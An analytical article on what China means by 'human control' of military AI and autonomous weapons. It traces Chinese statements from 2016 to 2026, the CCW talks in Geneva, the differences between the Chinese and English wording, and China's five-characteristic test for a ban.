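# What China Means by "Human Control" of Military AI

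## Background: four words for the human role in an attack

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Some types are decades old. Many warships carry guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles on their own, and some writers also count landmines as autonomous weapons. Governments worry more about weapons that would use artificial intelligence (AI) to search for targets in crowded, changing surroundings or to attack individual people. Since 2014 they have met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss what part a person must keep in the use of such weapons.

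China holds that the weapons must stay under human control and that humans must bear final responsibility. Almost every other military power endorses some human role, but in words that leave the role undefined. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, found that most states and commentators wanted some level of human control but had not agreed what the phrase meant, or whether a person should control the weapon itself, its "critical functions" of selecting and engaging targets, or each individual attack. American officials prefer the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, British policy since 2022 rules out systems that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement". Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, reports that some people take control to mean a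 hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer who coded part of the targeting software during development has already supplied a degree of it. A government's promise of human control therefore means little until one knows which person it covers, which decision, and when.

### The steps of an attack

An attack by a modern air force involves much more than a soldier pulling a trigger. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps for a target that turns up unexpectedly: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. The description below uses plainer words and combines fix and track.

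| Step | What happens | Where a person may act |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors detect a possible target | Commanders set priorities and choose where the sensors look |
| Identify | Sensors confirm what and where the object is, and follow it | Staff confirm the identification and may divert more sensors to it |
| Decide | Staff check the target against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate civilian harm and choose a weapon | An officer with the authority to do so approves the attack |
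| Strike | The order goes to the operator of the chosen weapon | The operator receives the order, understands it and fires |
| Assess | Sensors record the result | Staff judge whether to attack again |

The time available for an attack and the person who approves it both vary. Staff usually spend three to four days preparing a day's planned strikes, which the joint force commander approves in advance. With a fleeting target, the whole sequence may have to fit into minutes. Under US Air Force doctrine, whoever has the best picture of the situation holds the authority to engage a target, and a commander can delegate that authority to a staff officer or an aircrew. For some sensitive targets, someone above the commander of the whole operation may hold it. So even in one air force, "the human who decides" could be a pilot or somebody in a capital.

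Much of the human work also happens long before this. Ekelhof explains that in NATO operations, the alliance's governing council approves broad sets of targets before the military targeting process begins, and that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 percent of the targeting.

An autonomous weapon takes over the middle of the sequence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes it as carrying out general decisions that people made earlier. Those decisions take the form of a target profile, which *Target profiles* (2020), by the British disarmament group Article 36, defines as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. A profile might be a heat pattern common to armoured vehicles. The person who launches the weapon then decides that it may hit whatever matches the profile, within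 a certain area and for a certain time, rather than deciding to hit a particular vehicle.

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and diplomats often describe the human role by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle from detection to strike. A person in the loop approves each attack before it happens. A person on the loop supervises a weapon that will attack unless she stops it. When people are out of the loop, the weapon attacks without anyone approving the attack or supervising it.

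These positions describe how a force uses a weapon more than the weapon itself. Blanchard and Bruun note that the American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so independently. Someone inspecting the launcher could not tell which mode its crew would choose in a war.

There is some reason to consider in the loop the safest position. A supervisor on the loop has to notice an error and act on it in the little time available. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from a committee of experts who campaign for robot arms control, argues that people under that pressure suppress doubt and look for confirmation. Its example is the Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in the Iraq war of 2003, killing three aircrew. Most states accept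 the point in principle. Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020) records that they want human control to be more than a chance to abort at the final moment.

But human approval can also be a mere formality. AI decision-support systems only recommend targets, and a human then authorises the strike, so the human is formally in the loop. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own reasoning can turn that human into a passive approver. They cite Israel's Habsora system, which reportedly gives officers target recommendations in rapid cycles while people keep formal authority to strike. Attentive humans make mistakes too. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, reported that friendly fire caused 17 percent of US casualties in the major combat of 2003 in Iraq, and found more promise in making some critical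 decisions during earlier planning instead of in the heat of the moment. A person's position in the loop therefore determines when they can act, but how well they act depends on their information, time and training.

### Involvement, control, judgment, responsibility

In official statements about the human role, officials repeatedly use four words, often as if they were synonyms. The distinctions matter because a person involved in an attack may have control without judgment, judgment without control, or responsibility without either.

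Human involvement is the weakest of the four terms. It covers any human part in the use of a weapon, from design to the final order. An engineer who writes a target profile is involved in every strike that uses it, though she cannot stop the strike, does not know where or when it will happen, and may never have to answer for the result. Every weapon has some human involvement in this sense, so a promise of human involvement alone rules out no weapon. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) points out that even a fully autonomous weapon would have a human setting some parameters of its mission.

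Human control is the ability of a person to direct, limit or stop a weapon. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguishes control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment of use, and control through interaction with the machine while it operates. A person can have any of these kinds of control without using it. An operator who sits beside a Patriot in auto-fire mode with a working abort switch controls the battery. But she has not exercised judgment if she has not looked at the incoming track, or cannot tell why the system has classed it as a missile. Holland Michel complains that an armed force can have all the apparatus of control without obliging anyone to use it.

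Human judgment is a person's own assessment that an attack is lawful and justified. A legal adviser who reviews a strike and finds it lawful has exercised judgment, but may have no power to stop the strike. Judgment may also come long before the strike. A commander who satisfies himself that only warships are in a stretch of sea, then launches a munition he cannot recall, has exercised judgment but has no control after launch. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, places the essential human contribution at this earlier stage, when people decide under what circumstances a system may be used. Circumstances can change after that decision, for example if a ferry enters the area an hour later. Blanchard and Bruun are particularly concerned about this with weapons that operate for long periods or in busy surroundings.

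Human responsibility is the rule that a person or a state, never a machine, answers for what a weapon does. States accepted it in 2019 as one of eleven guiding principles for the Geneva talks. The rule does not specify what anyone must do before an attack, so a government can promise human responsibility without accepting any limit on how its weapons work. A commander could be answerable for a weapon that he did not aim, did not understand and could not have stopped. In practice, it may be hard to identify the right person, because designers, programmers, trainers and commanders all shape what an autonomous weapon does, and nobody may be able to reconstruct why the software produced a given output.

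### The duties in international humanitarian law

Existing law already requires some of this. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, imposes three relevant duties. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. These rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty to which China is a party. Article 36 of the treaty, from which the British group takes its name, requires states to review the legality of new weapons.

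The duties fall on people, since a machine has no legal obligations. Lawyers disagree about how close to the strike the human decision must be. Article 36 (2016) argues that because the treaty attaches these assessments to each "attack", a machine may not proceed from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgment. Roorda reads the law as not requiring the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians or weigh proportionality, as long as the effects of the human decision to use it are lawful.

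The treaty does not limit how long an attack may last or how much ground it may cover, and Article 36 concedes that one attack may include several strikes on several objects. If a commander may treat a week-long sweep of a province as a single attack, one judgment at the start covers everything the weapon hits. The group fears that autonomous weapons will stretch the concept of an attack in this way until the legal check is meaningless. Proportionality is also a problem because it has no formula. HCSS (2025), a Dutch research centre, warned that AI tools could reduce it to a numerical computation and push legal and ethical reasoning aside.

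The text of the law supports human judgment and human responsibility fairly firmly. Its support for human control during a strike is weaker and rests mostly on the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. States broadly accept that commanders may rely on machines within limits, but they have not settled what those limits are.

### Meaningful human control

The best-known attempt to settle them began with a British promise that sounds much like China's. On March 26, 2013 Lord Astor, a junior defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But the defence ministry's 2011 doctrine note had described letting a drone fire based on its sensors alone, without recourse to a human, as "only a small technical step", and as entirely legal if the system properly assessed the relevant principles. In a paper published on April 23, 2013,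 the group Article 36 compared the promise with the doctrine and asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) records that the group hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that day. In IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines*, Article 36's director, Thomas Nash, welcomed the promise but said Britain might sleepwalk into accepting autonomous weapons unless ministers explained what they meant.

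The adjective was there to add conditions. In 2013 the group named three:

- the operator and the planners have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects;
- a human takes a positive action to start the attack;
- those who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

By 2016 Article 36 had added that the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that a person must be able to intervene in time when a weapon operates for a long period. Pressing "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not count as human control. The group also inferred that, in equally complex surroundings, a weapon that operates independently over a larger area or for a longer time is under less human control.

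Even the people who developed the idea describe it in different ways. Heather Roff, who worked on it with Article 36 from 2014, wrote in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that it had never meant a person had to press a button for every shot. She argues that nobody physically controls an arrow or a missile after its release, and that what matters is the rules and processes people establish before, during and after a war. She also reports that Richard Moyes, who coined the phrase, privately called it a "political concept" for bringing states to the negotiating table. Article 36 was fairly open about this purpose, and in 2016 it called the phrase a space for discussion and negotiation.

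Critics find that too loose for a legal standard. In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), Masoud Zamani reviews the elements that states gave the UN Secretary-General in 2024, including the ability to limit a weapon's targets, area and duration and to interrupt or deactivate it. He objects that they mix legal duties with technical features and suit some weapons poorly, such as munitions that cannot return once launched. The United States rejects the emphasis on "control" altogether. Still, "meaningful human control" has one advantage over plain "human control", because a government that accepted the 2013 conditions would have to show what its operator knew and did, and could be found not to have met them.

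### The talks in Geneva

*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes how the phrase entered diplomacy through papers that Article 36 wrote in 2013 and 2014 for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a treaty of the early 1980s that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. It has 128 states parties, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. After some years of informal meetings, the parties handed the subject of "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met formally since 2017. There is still no agreed definition of LAWS.

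The GGE's mandate, as reproduced in Anand and Puscas's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), is to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". It can therefore recommend only what no state objects to, which in effect gives each state a veto. Gerald Mako observes in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that delegates tend to water down ambitious proposals to secure agreement. The treaty's Review Conference of November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American and Russian opposition. Under the consensus rule, an agreed phrase about the human role shows that no government refused it, but governments may have accepted it for incompatible reasons. Their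 separate statements are better evidence of what each one means.

Foreign ministry diplomats represent China in Geneva. Beijing has set out its views on these weapons mainly in their statements to the GGE, according to Mako's account for the Lieber Institute. The defence ministry speaks for the armed forces to the press and to foreign militaries. The Chinese Communist Party's Central Military Commission commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which is the party's armed forces.

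## What China's official statements say

In December 2016, China's *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) called for a definition of autonomous weapons first and did not ask for human control. The definition would have to settle the levels of autonomy, the differences between automation, autonomy and remote control, and the human role, for which China wanted "a strict definition".

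China doubted that lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) could be lawful. It questioned whether such a weapon could tell soldiers from civilians, held that it was "incapable of proportionate decisions", and expected difficulty holding anyone accountable for its use. It considered national weapons reviews insufficient because they differ from state to state and their findings are not binding. China therefore supported a legally binding protocol on the use of LAWS, similar to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which forbids states to use or transfer such lasers but not to develop them. In the meantime, it asked states to be cautious and, above all, to avoid indiscriminate use against civilians.

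### The 2018 call for a ban on use

Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found that China's next paper, in April 2018, no longer supported a protocol. China now asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". The paper also listed five characteristics of LAWS, which were the origin of China's later five-part test. One was the absence of "human intervention and control" during the entire task.

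In another passage, China wrote that human–machine interaction helps to prevent indiscriminate killing caused by "breakaway from human control". That phrase describes a machine that escapes its users' control, which is a different problem from a machine that works as intended but attacks a target nobody has approved.

Within days, the delegation went further than its own paper, telling the GGE on April 13 of its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) welcomed this as a first and added China to its list of countries calling for a ban, which grew that week from 22 to 26. Campaigners also asked how far the proposal went. According to Kania, the delegation stressed that it was "limited to use only". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) still listed China in its later report on the meeting.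 The proposal was less new than the campaign suggested, since China had backed a protocol on use in 2016, though without the word "ban".

Such a treaty would ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons, so China could still research, build, test and stockpile them. Kania notes that the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day. A ban on use would not have prohibited the contest. It would still have some value, because armed forces have less reason to pay for weapons they are not allowed to use. But a state with a stockpile can abandon the ban within days, and other governments cannot tell in peacetime whether it plans to.

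### The wording since 2021

On December 13, 2021, Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, submitted a position paper to the Sixth Review Conference. He described it as China's first proposal for rules on military AI as a whole, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2021). The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) says more about the human role than China's 2025 submissions do. It states that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control" and that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". It also calls on countries to provide "necessary human-machine interaction" across a weapon's whole life cycle, regard "human as the final subject of responsibility", set up an accountability mechanism for AI, and train operators.

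The suspension clause is the most concrete of these. To suspend a weapon at any time, a person needs a working link to it, a way to see what it is doing, and the authority to stop it. Taken literally, the clause would rule out many ordinary missiles, which nobody can call back after launch, but presumably China did not mean that. The words "relevant" and "efforts must be made" leave an armed force room to decide which weapons need the function.

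In November 2022 China gave the CCW's annual meeting a paper on the ethics of AI in general. China Daily (2022) distinguished it from the previous year's paper, which "focused on regulating military applications". *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* (China Justice Observer, 2022) summarises the 2022 paper's main points: governments should put ethics first, set up accountability mechanisms, and define the responsibilities and powers of those who work with AI. None of the points it lists concerns control of a weapon.

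Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, describes it as stressing human oversight of military AI, but the foreign ministry's one-sentence summary of the military part, written in 2025, mentions only a "prudent and responsible attitude". On November 30, 2023, defence ministry spokesman Wu Qian cited the initiative and spoke of ensuring that relevant weapon systems stay under human control "forever" (永远) (Ministry of National Defense, *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用*, 2023).

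In April 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, China's reply to a General Assembly resolution on military AI. It repeats most of the 2021 paper's ideas, including final human responsibility and human control of relevant weapon systems, but omits the suspension clause. China's *Working paper* of November 27, 2025, addressed to the CCW parties, does not mention human control. That omission may not mean much, since the paper covers the whole convention and is largely about landmines.

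Officials then returned to the subject four times in 2026:

- On March 11 the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin called for "human primacy" in military uses of AI.
- On June 15 the disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that relevant weapon systems should remain under human control "at all times", as summarised in Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).
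- On September 23 Fu Cong, China's permanent representative to the UN, told the Security Council that states should ensure that humans always hold the final decision-making power (最终决策权). The report is in Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026).
- On October 8 Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that humans "must remain the ultimate responsible actors" and that relevant weapons "must remain under human control". These quotations come from China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026).

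The table applies the same questions to each text.

| Text | Which human? | Control of what? | When, and how much? | Force of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW paper, Dec 2016 | Left for a definition | LAWS, also undefined | Left for a definition | China "supports" a binding protocol on use |
| CCW paper and ban call, Apr 2018 | Nobody specified | Fully autonomous lethal weapons | No degree given | "Desire to negotiate" a ban on use |
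| Military AI paper, Dec 2021 | "Human"; operators appear only as people to train | "Relevant weapon systems" | Suspension "at any time"; "necessary" interaction | "Must" for control, "efforts must be made" for suspension |
| AI ethics paper, Nov 2022 (summary) | Governments and those who work with AI | AI in general | Not stated | Governments "should" |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, Oct 2023 (ministry's summary) | All countries, especially major ones | Military AI | "Prudent and responsible" | An appeal |
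| Wu Qian, Nov 2023 | Humankind | Relevant weapon systems | "Forever" | China "is willing to" work towards it |
| Reply to the UN, Apr 2025 | Humankind; people | Relevant weapon systems | Not stated | A suggestion containing a "must" |
| CCW paper, Nov 2025 | Nobody specified | No control clause | Not stated | China "advocates" principles |
| Jiang Bin, Mar 2026 | People | Military uses of AI; in English also weapons | AI must not "excessively" affect war decisions | "Should" in Chinese, "must" in English |
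| Shen Jian, Jun 2026 (summary) | "Human" | Relevant weapon systems | "At all times" | "Should" |
| Fu Cong, Sep 2026 (summary) | Humankind | An unspecified final decision | "Always" | States "should" |
| Sun Xiaobo, Oct 2026 (summaries) | Humankind | Relevant weapon systems | Not stated | "Must" in English |

### Who, what and when

None of these texts assigns control to a particular person, such as a commander or an operator, so an engineer, a drone pilot or a head of state would each satisfy the wording. The 2021 paper comes closest by mentioning operators, but China asked only that they be trained.

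China's statements on human control almost always refer to "relevant" weapons. China does not define the word in the papers of 2021 and April 2025, so a reader cannot tell whether it covers an air-defence gun in automatic mode or only weapons that act more independently. Software that recommends targets to an officer is clearly a military use of AI, but it may not count as a weapon system, in which case the control clause does not apply to it.

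The words "forever", "always" and "at all times" seem to specify when humans must have control, but they don't require anyone to use it. A commander might even argue that a munition he cannot recall is still under human control because he set its target and search area. Fu Cong's "final decision-making power" could mean the decision to fire, to launch an operation or to go to war. It is still a stronger phrase than "final responsibility", because a decision has to come before the attack.

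In the 2021 paper, how much human–machine interaction is "necessary" depends on the combat environment and the characteristics of the weapon. The amount would therefore vary, and each armed force would set it for itself. In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) similarly found "many shades of grey" in China's understanding of the subject.

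The sentences that contain "must" are recommendations to all countries, even though the word sounds binding. A government can bind itself by a public declaration. The International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France's statements about ending its atmospheric nuclear tests had bound France, because France intended them as an undertaking. But "countries need to", the usual construction in the 2021 paper, is hard to read as an undertaking by China. China introduced its positions of April 2025 with "We would like to suggest the following". Wu Qian used "forever" in describing what China "is willing to" (愿) do, which is to talk with others, seek consensus and so ensure control, and he did not announce a rule for the PLA.

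### What changed and what stayed

The main change over the decade is that China moved from writing about autonomous weapons, in 2016 and 2018, to writing about military AI in general, from 2021. Its doubts that the weapons could comply with the law gave way to advice on using the technology responsibly. The papers of 2021 and 2025 do not repeat the flat claim that an autonomous weapon cannot judge proportionality. In April 2025 China asked that military AI "comply with international humanitarian law", which assumes that it can.

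China's support for a treaty has varied. It backed a binding protocol in December 2016, left it out of the April 2018 paper, and called for a ban on use a few days later. Mako reports that by October 2025 China wanted a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature".

China's reply of April 2025 also omits the concrete parts of the 2021 paper, "human suspension at any time" and interaction across the weapon's life cycle, though they would be expected there. China has not withdrawn either, and both the reply and its working paper of November 2025 refer to the 2021 paper with approval. A diplomat could still quote the suspension clause to Beijing, but Chinese officials repeat the shorter formula.

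Since 2021, China has consistently called for humans to bear final responsibility and for relevant weapons to stay under human control. It has also repeated related demands, especially that no country seek absolute military advantage through AI. In a working paper on LAWS, China (2022) wanted states to weigh humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defense development", and the CCW paper of November 2025 contains much the same idea.

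### The Chinese and English terms

Several of the texts exist in both languages, and the versions do not always match.

| Chinese | Literal sense | English versions |
|---|---|---|
| 以人为本 | taking people as the basis | "people-centered" |
| 智能向善 | (artificial) intelligence directed towards good | "AI for good" |
| 人类是最终责任主体 | humankind is the final bearer of responsibility | "human as the final subject of responsibility"; "ultimate responsible actors" |
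| 由人控制 | controlled by people, or by a person | "under human control" |
| 处于人类控制之下 | under the control of humankind | "under human control" |
| 由人主导 | led by people | "human primacy"; "human-led"; apparently also "human control" |

China's April 2025 text uses 人类 for responsibility and 人 for control, but the English uses "human" for both. 人类 means humankind, as opposed to machines. English readers who know the debate about keeping a human "in the loop" may take "human" to mean an operator at a console, but 人类 does not suggest an individual. Because a court cannot try humankind, 人, which can mean one person, is a little closer to what a lawyer would need.

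The English version of China's April 2025 submission is firmer than the Chinese in one place and softer in another. In the Chinese version, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, the control clause reads 确保由人控制相关武器系统 ("ensure that people control the relevant weapon systems"). The English uses "must" as well as "ensure". But the Chinese heading presents the whole list as positions that China advocates (主张), while the English presents it only as suggestions.

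The Chinese and English versions differ most in Jiang Bin's statement of March 2026, which China's Ministry of National Defense published in both languages side by side in *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. In Chinese, Jiang said that military uses of AI should (应) be led by people (由人主导). The English version reads "human primacy must be upheld" and adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control", a clause missing from the Chinese. Wu Qian made the same demand in Chinese in 2023, as did Sun Xiaobo in October 2026, so the omission does not show that Beijing hides it at home. More likely, a translator or press officer added the standard wording to the English.

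"Human primacy" is also an odd translation. It suggests that humans are more important than machines, while 主导 means leading or directing. *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (MLex, 2026) uses "human-led" in its summary, which is closer. An officer who sets the aims of an operation and lets software choose the targets could claim to lead it, so "human-led" is a weaker commitment than "human-controlled".

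The same phrase, 由人主导, seems to have been translated as "human control" in October. Xinhua's Chinese summary of Sun Xiaobo's speech, carried by the Ningbo news site 中国宁波网 as *中国代表：日本已成为威胁地区和平稳定的突出因素* (2026), lists 由人主导 first, followed by final responsibility and human control of weapons. In English, China Daily lists four principles, beginning with "human control". Both are press accounts, and a reporter may have simplified the wording, but anyone who relied on the English alone would take 由人主导 and human control of weapons for the same idea.

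The Chinese and English versions of China's November 2025 paper describe the purpose of the Geneva talks differently. In the Chinese version, *工作文件* (2025), the CCW provides a platform for regulating (规范) military uses of the technology. In the English version, it is a platform for "exploring and agreeing on possible recommendations on options". The English follows the cautious language of diplomatic mandates, and a delegate who wanted to resist a treaty could quote it more easily than the Chinese.

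### Has China adopted "meaningful human control"?

In 2016 China insisted on a strict definition of the human role and would not accept in its place "such vague concepts as 'human judgement' or 'meaningful human control'". The first phrase is close to the American preference and the second is the one campaigners use, so China rejected both sides' wording. Neither phrase appears in its papers of 2021, April 2025 or November 2025. This written record is evidence against Mako's claim that China has kept to a clear position in the GGE that autonomous weapons must stay under "Meaningful Human Control".

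Mako cites as supporting evidence that Chinese delegates keep insisting on systems "always under human control". They do say this, but the phrase leaves out the word "meaningful" and the conditions Article 36 attached to it, such as adequate information about the target and its surroundings. A delegate may well have said "meaningful human control" in a meeting at some point, but that would not amount to a position China has submitted in writing.

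China's 2016 objection to the phrase "meaningful human control" was reasonable. Campaigners accepted that states disagreed about what the phrase meant. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots argued in 2018 that negotiators could best settle this while writing a treaty, whereas China wanted the definition first. But China's later papers use the term "human control", which is vaguer than the phrase it rejected, and China has not strictly defined it.

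### People-centred AI, AI for good and human dignity

China's statements use three ethical terms alongside the legal ones. In the April 2025 reply, "people-centered" is the heading for final responsibility, human control, and respect for human dignity and human rights, and it adds no test of its own. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs offered to discuss the concept further with all parties and "build consensus continuously", so it treats the meaning as still open.

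Under the heading "AI for good", China wanted military AI to contribute to peace, comply with international humanitarian law and "strive to reduce collateral casualties". The last two points repeat existing legal obligations, but the wording on casualties is weaker than the law. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do what is feasible to minimise civilian harm, so an armed force could reduce casualties a little and still break the rule. In November 2025 the English changed to "strive to minimize", which is closer to the treaty, but the Chinese words (努力减少附带伤亡) were identical and China's position had not changed.

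An appeal to dignity could have added the most to existing law. Many opponents of autonomous weapons argue that a machine should never decide to kill anyone, even an enemy soldier who may lawfully be attacked, because that treats a person as an object to process. International humanitarian law does not explicitly prohibit this, and China has not drawn this conclusion in its papers. Jiang Bin came nearest when he condemned giving algorithms the power of life and death (生杀大权). But in the same sentence he objected to AI that "excessively" affects war decisions, and so accepted that it may affect them somewhat. He was also answering a question about the United States. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) shows that the question concerned reports that the Department of War had demanded unrestricted military use of American companies' AI and that US forces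 had used AI tools extensively against Venezuela and Iran.

The 2021 paper also includes the qualification that countries should "observe national or regional ethical norms" when they develop and use these weapons. If each country applies its own norms, the ethical language gives outsiders no common standard for criticising Chinese practice. The April 2025 reply has a similar provision for countries to refine their ethical guidelines "based on their national conditions".

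### Wording as evidence of intent

It is fairly safe to conclude that China's formula on human control is a settled position and that its vagueness is deliberate. Diplomats and defence spokesmen have used nearly the same wording before different audiences for several years. In 2016 China itself named the missing elements, including the "mode of human involvement", and asked for a strict definition of them, so its officials have known for a decade what a precise commitment would have to contain.

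The texts do not show why China has not made one. A government could have written these sentences whether it planned to keep a person in charge of every attack or to delegate most attacks to machines. Omissions are also poor evidence. The 2025 reply to the UN may have dropped the suspension clause because somebody objected to it, or because the reply was short.

Kania warned in 2018 that China's diplomacy on these weapons might not match its military's approach. Defence ministry spokesmen now use the diplomats' phrases, so such a difference no longer shows in public wording. But spokesmen do not give orders to units. An order or manual specifying who in the PLA must approve an attack would be much better evidence of the military's approach, and none of these statements refers to one.

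## Which weapons China would ban, and who answers for the rest

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) gives the fullest account of which autonomous weapons Beijing would ban. Chinese diplomats submitted the three-page paper to the GGE that summer, proposing that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. They reasoned that an attack has several stages, and that a weapon that works by itself in some of them does not necessarily kill indiscriminately. A general ban could therefore deprive countries of legitimate means of defence. They also saw no humanitarian problem with autonomy that plays no part in killing, as in a highly autonomous reconnaissance drone.

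China suggested modeling the ban on the blinding lasers protocol, as it had in 2016. That protocol permits development, so an armed force could presumably still build and test an unacceptable weapon under such a ban.

### The five characteristics

China gave unacceptable weapons five basic characteristics:

- **Lethality:** the weapon has "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means".
- **Autonomy:** there is no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task".
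- **Impossibility of termination:** once the weapon has started, nobody has any way to stop it.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

The list repeats China's April 2018 paper almost word for word, but in 2018 the five characteristics described LAWS as a whole, so a weapon that lacked one of them did not count as LAWS. In 2022 they described only the worst autonomous weapons, and China accepted that states should regulate others.

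Some of the characteristics are common in ordinary weapons. An artillery shell is lethal, and nobody can call it back once it is fired. An old anti-personnel landmine arguably has all five characteristics except evolution: it kills, it works without human involvement once buried, nobody can switch it off from a distance, and it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it.

The autonomy criterion is hard to apply because China did not specify when the "task" begins. If it begins when an officer assigns the mission, every weapon involves some human intervention, so none is autonomous. If it begins at launch, many existing missiles count as autonomous because no one intervenes during their flight.

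A Chinese delegate addressed a similar problem in March 2026, according to an automatic transcript of the talks, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Delegates were discussing GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025), which characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Under one clause, a weapon would still count even if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets. She found this vague and asked whether setting parameters amounts to human intervention. If it does, she argued, such weapons should not count as lethal autonomous weapons. She wanted the GGE to discuss the clause further or delete it.

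She did not commit China to an answer. But if China does regard setting parameters as intervention, then an operator who enters "tanks, this valley, the next two hours" before launch has intervened, and the ban does not cover the weapon. Canada's delegate took the opposite view at the same meeting, saying that setting target parameters is not enough human involvement to ensure proportionality and precaution. In September the GGE's chair recorded a similar understanding, according to a United Nations transcript. Under that understanding, the GGE's text still covers a weapon if people choose only a category of targets and the system picks the objects within it. China may still interpret its own test differently.

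The lethality criterion causes less trouble. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, lists China among the governments that want to keep the word "lethal" in the characterisation. Under the 2022 wording, an autonomous drone that only jams radios would be outside the class. A drone that hunts radars and carries a warhead would probably meet the lethality criterion even though its target is equipment, because the criterion concerns the payload.

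Whether a weapon has evolved depends on what people expected of it, and China did not specify which people. An engineer who builds a weapon to learn presumably expects it to learn, so a manufacturer could describe almost any new behaviour as foreseen. China recognised part of the problem and encouraged "more specific evaluation criteria" for both autonomy and evolution, but it offered none.

### Must a weapon have all five?

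The text supports a cumulative reading, in which the ban covers only weapons that have all five characteristics. China first described the class, but when it proposed a ban, it referred to systems "with all of the five characteristics". Lethality is one of the five, so a lethal weapon can have any of sixteen combinations of the other four, and the ban would cover only the combination that includes them all.

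An engineer can easily move a weapon out of that one combination by adding an abort link, even if nobody ever uses it. A commander can do the same by requiring a person to approve one step of the mission. As Kania pointed out about the 2018 list, even limited human involvement or a failsafe that shuts the weapon down after a malfunction would be enough.

China's wording gives some support to a more open reading, in which the five characteristics are only examples. China wrote that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" these five. On this reading, the ban certainly covers a weapon that has all five, but states may also find a weapon with fewer unacceptable. One characteristic cannot always be enough, because a ban based on lethality alone would cover every rifle. The open reading therefore needs another rule about which characteristics matter most,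 and China has not supplied one.

The same phrase could even make the class smaller. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list, and the list is incomplete, negotiators may add a sixth, and each addition would exclude more weapons.

A lawyer might give the phrase little weight, since the version that China (2022) circulated in July is labeled "Unofficial Translation". The explicit reference to "all of the five" is better evidence of what China proposed to ban.

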